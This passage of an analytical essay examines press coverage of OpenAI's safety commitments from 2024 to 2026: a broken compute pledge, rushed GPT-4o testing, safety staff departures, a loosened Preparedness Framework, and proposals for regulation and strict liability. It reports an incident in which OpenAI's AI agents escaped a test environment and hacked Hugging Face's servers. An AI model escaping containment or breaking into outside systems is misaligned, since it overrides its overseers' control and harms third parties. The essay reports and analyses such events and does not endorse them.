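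Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or connect the dismissals to METR. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

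The three replied with a public letter on 8 October and with separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

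It is impossible to say who is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI could have had a good reason to dismiss people who passed on secrets about its systems, and Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of its infrastructure. But because the company refuses to be specific, its remaining staff have to guess what they may share, which is what the three said they feared. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, agreed that the three were unlikely to qualify legally as whistleblowers.

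Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticised OpenAI under their own names within days, unlike most of the people who left in 2024. The dispute over them concerned confidential information and their jobs. Hilton had warned that this could happen when OpenAI gave up its control over vested equity.

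## What Kahn concluded about OpenAI's commitment to safety

### The argument of 21 May 2024

Kahn gave his own view in his newsletter on the afternoon of 21 May 2024, a few hours after his exclusive appeared. He began with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had said that Altman asked to use her voice for ChatGPT, that she declined, and that he approached her again just before the launch of GPT-4o, which featured a similar voice. OpenAI called the resemblance a coincidence and paused the voice. Kahn wrote that the timing "certainly sounds suspicious". He then cited Leike's criticisms, the exit agreements and the computing pledge as further reasons to doubt the company's word.

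He drew his general conclusion only from the pledge. The argument is short:

1. In July 2023 OpenAI made a prominent public promise about safety, to give the superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured.
2. OpenAI did not keep that promise.
3. People should therefore "think twice about any other promises the company makes".

The third step follows from the second only if a company's treatment of one prominent promise indicates how it will treat others. Kahn didn't argue for this assumption. It is reasonable for promises of the same kind, meaning those that are voluntary, unenforceable and hard for outsiders to check. Many AI safety promises in 2024 fitted that description, including one in the news items beneath Kahn's essay. OpenAI had just joined Google, Meta and Cohere in pledging to develop AI safely at a summit in Seoul. But a business customer can sue if a company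 breaks a contract, so "any other promises" is too broad, although the advice to "think twice" is mild.

Kahn said his conclusion held "no matter what one thinks about the prospect of superintelligence", and he was right. A reader who considers superintelligence a fantasy probably thinks the superalignment team was a waste of chips, and may be pleased that OpenAI kept it short of them. But she has still learned that the company can announce a commitment with great fanfare and then not carry it out, which ought to bother her if she relies on OpenAI's assurances about her private data.

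Kahn's judgement is about whether OpenAI can be trusted. It has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, since a company could keep all its promises and still build something dangerous. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's models were unsafe.

### How well the argument holds up

The pledge's vague wording is hardly a defence of OpenAI, because nobody can rely on a promise so loose that it is impossible to tell whether the company has kept it. OpenAI gave itself four years and did not say how much computing power the team would get each year, so it could have meant to deliver most of it near the end. On that reading, it had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. But it closed the team after ten months and gave no sign that it would keep the promise. It might still have given the reassigned researchers their share, though it did not tell Kahn so when he asked for comment.

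OpenAI may also have changed its mind in good faith. Altman and Brockman emphasised testing in their reply to Leike. If they had come to think that testing did more for safety than the team's research, moving the chips elsewhere would have been responsible. But they could have announced the change, as they had announced the pledge. Instead, according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests while the pledge was still its public position. Good faith would mean that the company hadn't lied in July 2023, but Kahn's advice would still hold, because someone deciding whether to rely on a promise cares more about whether the company will keep it than about its reasons for breaking it.

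The sources' anonymity is a more serious problem, because the second step of Kahn's argument depends on them. Leike complained under his own name that the team had been short of computing power. This supports the sources' claim about the shortage but not their claim about the 20%, since a team can receive everything the company promised and still run short. A reader who gives no weight to anonymous sources should therefore reject Kahn's argument as he stated it, and would find the exit agreements better evidence of whether OpenAI's word can be trusted, since that evidence rests on documents its executives signed.

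### Microsoft's reputation

Most of the newsletter was about Microsoft, which had built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models and sold access to those models through its cloud service. The day before, *Fortune* had published Kahn's cover story on Satya Nadella, for which Kahn had followed him around Southeast Asia. Nadella told Kahn he worried about missing the next big change in technology and about Microsoft losing its "license to operate". He meant a social contract based on public trust and on the company's contribution to growth in the countries where it did business.

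Kahn thought OpenAI's "growing public trust deficit" could also damage Microsoft's reputation, and that if the drama continued, Nadella "may decide a decoupling is in order". Microsoft already had alternatives. It had invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and a smaller sum in the French developer Mistral. It had also hired Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, and much of the staff of his start-up, Inflection.

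Kahn had no direct evidence that Nadella was considering a break with OpenAI. Executives at both companies had told him they were happy with the partnership, but he noted that they had spoken to him before the events of that May.

Two years later, *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) described how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had loosened. When Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, the two companies gave up their exclusive arrangement, so OpenAI could make deals with other cloud providers and Microsoft could use other companies' models. In November 2025 Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. But Microsoft and OpenAI were still far from separate, because Microsoft kept a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to its technology until 2032.

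Kahn was right that Microsoft would want to depend less on OpenAI, but the reasons he gave in 2026 were almost entirely commercial. The companies had argued over computing capacity, intellectual property, customers and the size of Microsoft's stake, and many businesses had come to prefer Anthropic's models for complex work. He traced Nadella's wish for a fallback to Altman's firing in November 2023, which OpenAI's board told Nadella about only minutes before announcing it. Both the firing and Suleyman's move to Microsoft in March 2024 came before the superalignment team closed. Nothing in Kahn's later account suggests that broken safety promises played a part.

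### The October 2024 investigation

The pledge concerned research on AI systems that did not yet exist. Leike had also complained that OpenAI neglected everyday safety work, and the investigation that Kahn wrote with Goldman and Kali Hays provided evidence on that. It appeared on 1 October 2024, six days after Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and research vice president Barret Zoph all announced that they were leaving OpenAI.

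Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had allowed only nine days for safety tests of GPT-4o, which had to launch before Google's developer conference. One source said staff worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the date. The safety teams begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move. The teams had not finished or checked all their tests by launch day, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

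After the launch, the source said, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for "persuasion", a measure of how well a model can change people's minds or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated the model a "medium" risk on this measure, but the researcher told colleagues it might be "high". OpenAI had said it would not release a model that was a "high" or "critical" risk on any measure.

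OpenAI denied this account. It said only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released a model, and that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process". It blamed the higher persuasion ratings on a flaw in the later tests, and added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

The company therefore accepted that some tests had produced higher ratings and disputed only whether those tests were sound, which outsiders can't judge without seeing them. The number of users is weak evidence either way, because people don't usually report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. The reporters' case that the schedule was rushed is fairly good. The *Wall Street Journal* had already published parts of the story, and the reporters confirmed those parts with several sources of their own.

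Their evidence on o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI unveiled on 12 September, is weaker. They wrote that many staff had thought o1 was not ready, but the details seem to come from one person, who said some employees considered it too inconsistent and not safe enough. According to this source, Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress potential investors, and the launch went ahead over the objections of many of Murati's teams. The post-training team, which adjusts a finished model to make it more helpful and safer, was still working on o1 after it came out.

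OpenAI replied with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said the release had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. They probably knew more about the tests than most employees did, but they were also defending a process they were responsible for overseeing. Their statement does not contradict the source's account, because staff could have objected to a release that turned out to be safe.

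The reporters also wrote that OpenAI had grown from fewer than 800 employees at the time of the November 2023 firing to nearly 1,800 by October 2024. Many of the new employees came from large technology companies and worked in areas such as product management and sales. One source said there were now fewer conversations about research and more about products. OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterisations but said that turning a research laboratory into a global company "requires growth and adaptation".

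Some employees welcomed the departures. They described the departing colleagues as too academic or too worried about safety, and so reluctant to release anything, and they hoped for fewer internal quarrels. They disagreed with Leike about whether the change was good but agreed that people who put safety first were losing influence. Their agreement is useful evidence because they had no grievance against the company.

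### "Nearly half" of the safety researchers

The October article also reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in the previous six months, "raising questions about the company's commitment to safety". It did not give a source for the figure.

It almost certainly comes from an interview that one of them had published five weeks earlier. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, the study of how to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 were left. That makes about 14 departures, or 47%. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman.

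Unlike Goldman's article, the October article presents Kokotajlo's estimate as fact, although he had left OpenAI in April and was counting partly from outside. Both articles describe the departures as resignations, but OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers that spring, and they may be among the 14.

The most important change is from AGI safety staff to "safety researchers" in general. Goldman had noted that OpenAI employed other people to work on the safety of its current models. If there were 40 of them and none had left, OpenAI would have lost 14 of 70 safety researchers, or a fifth. The real number is unknown, so the October figure could be badly wrong, and a reader could easily take it to mean that half the people testing ChatGPT had left.

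Kokotajlo's figures still imply a serious decline in AGI safety staff, from about 4% of employees to about 1%, since OpenAI more than doubled in size over roughly the same period. He did not think the staff who left had acted together. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said, though he could not speak for all of them. He also told Goldman that some members of the old superalignment team were doing similar work in other parts of OpenAI. The company replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

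### What Kahn has written since

Kahn has not withdrawn his judgement of May 2024. He has extended it to other companies, and he now puts much more emphasis on regulation. In his essay of 21 May, he did not mention regulation, and the only penalty he suggested for OpenAI was the loss of a business partner. He discussed regulation in his newsletter a week later, and by the end of the year it was central to his argument.

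In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1 with a system card, which describes a model and the results of its safety tests. In *Top AI labs aren’t doing enough to ensure AI is safe*, Kahn (2024) relayed Zvi Mowshowitz's point that the card did not describe the model the public was getting, because OpenAI had kept improving o1 during the tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company tested any significantly more capable version. Kahn replied that "we'll just have to take Roon's word for it". He pointed out that a drug company can't change an approved pill without convincing the regulator that it is still safe.

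Kahn blamed competition and the almost complete lack of regulation, and did not treat the problem as peculiar to OpenAI. He also reported the safety grades that a panel of experts had given the leading developers, in an assessment commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, Meta got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C.

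This explanation is in slight tension with the argument from May. If competition would push any company in OpenAI's position to cut corners, a broken promise is evidence less about OpenAI than about voluntary promises in general. Kahn's reporting the following spring fits the view that the problem is general. According to Goldman (2025), Kahn and Beatrice Nolan found that Google had released its latest model without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits.

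That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which contained the risk limits at issue over GPT-4o. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explained in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer test models for persuasion before release, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken suitable precautions. Goldman and Kahn added that it might release a "critical" one if a rival had already done so. The line they quoted from the framework is milder, since OpenAI refers there only to a rival's "high-risk" system and writes that it "may adjust" its requirements.

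OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", with stronger requirements for reducing them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, which meant OpenAI was dropping a test on which its scores had been rising. There was a respectable reason to drop it, since a safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to measure before release. This fits OpenAI's earlier complaint about flawed tests.

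Other experts were less forgiving. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, said the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Kahn had made a very similar argument the year before, but he and Goldman did not give their own verdict this time. The case against OpenAI is also weaker than it was over the computing pledge, because the company published this change.

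Kahn's harshest comments, in April 2026, were about Altman personally. The *New Yorker* had published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz under a headline questioning whether Altman could be trusted. In *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?*, Kahn (2026) wrote that it was hard to finish the piece and conclude that he could. He said it raised the question of whether Altman cared about safety at all or had found it a convenient way to attract money and researchers and keep regulators away. As in 2024, he also discussed the business consequences, this time for OpenAI's hopes of going public. But he was responding to other journalists' work and acknowledged that much of it repeated known facts. He included no reply from Altman.

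The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether it would finally lead to binding safety rules. Security researcher Jake Williams told them he suspected that OpenAI's controls had failed, and that if they had, this was a "total loss of trust moment" for OpenAI's business customers. Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI then slowed work on its most advanced models because of safety concerns. The slowdown counts against the idea that the company always puts products first, though it took a serious accident to prompt it.

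OpenAI gave the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, only six days in its offices. It limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face and did not let them use the internal model that was largely responsible. It had also failed to keep about a tenth of the agents' activity logs. In 2024 Kahn had advised people to be wary of what OpenAI told them, but this does little to help investigators when the company decides what they can see. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that it was "imperative" to have a regulator that could investigate such incidents and force companies to hand over evidence.

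By October 2026 he was considering another remedy. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) discussed strict liability, a legal rule that would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had not been careless. His example was the owner of a tiger, who in many places is responsible for anyone it hurts, regardless of precautions. Under such a rule, a company's safety promises would matter much less, because it would have to pay whether or not it kept them. Kahn was not fully persuaded, and warned that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.
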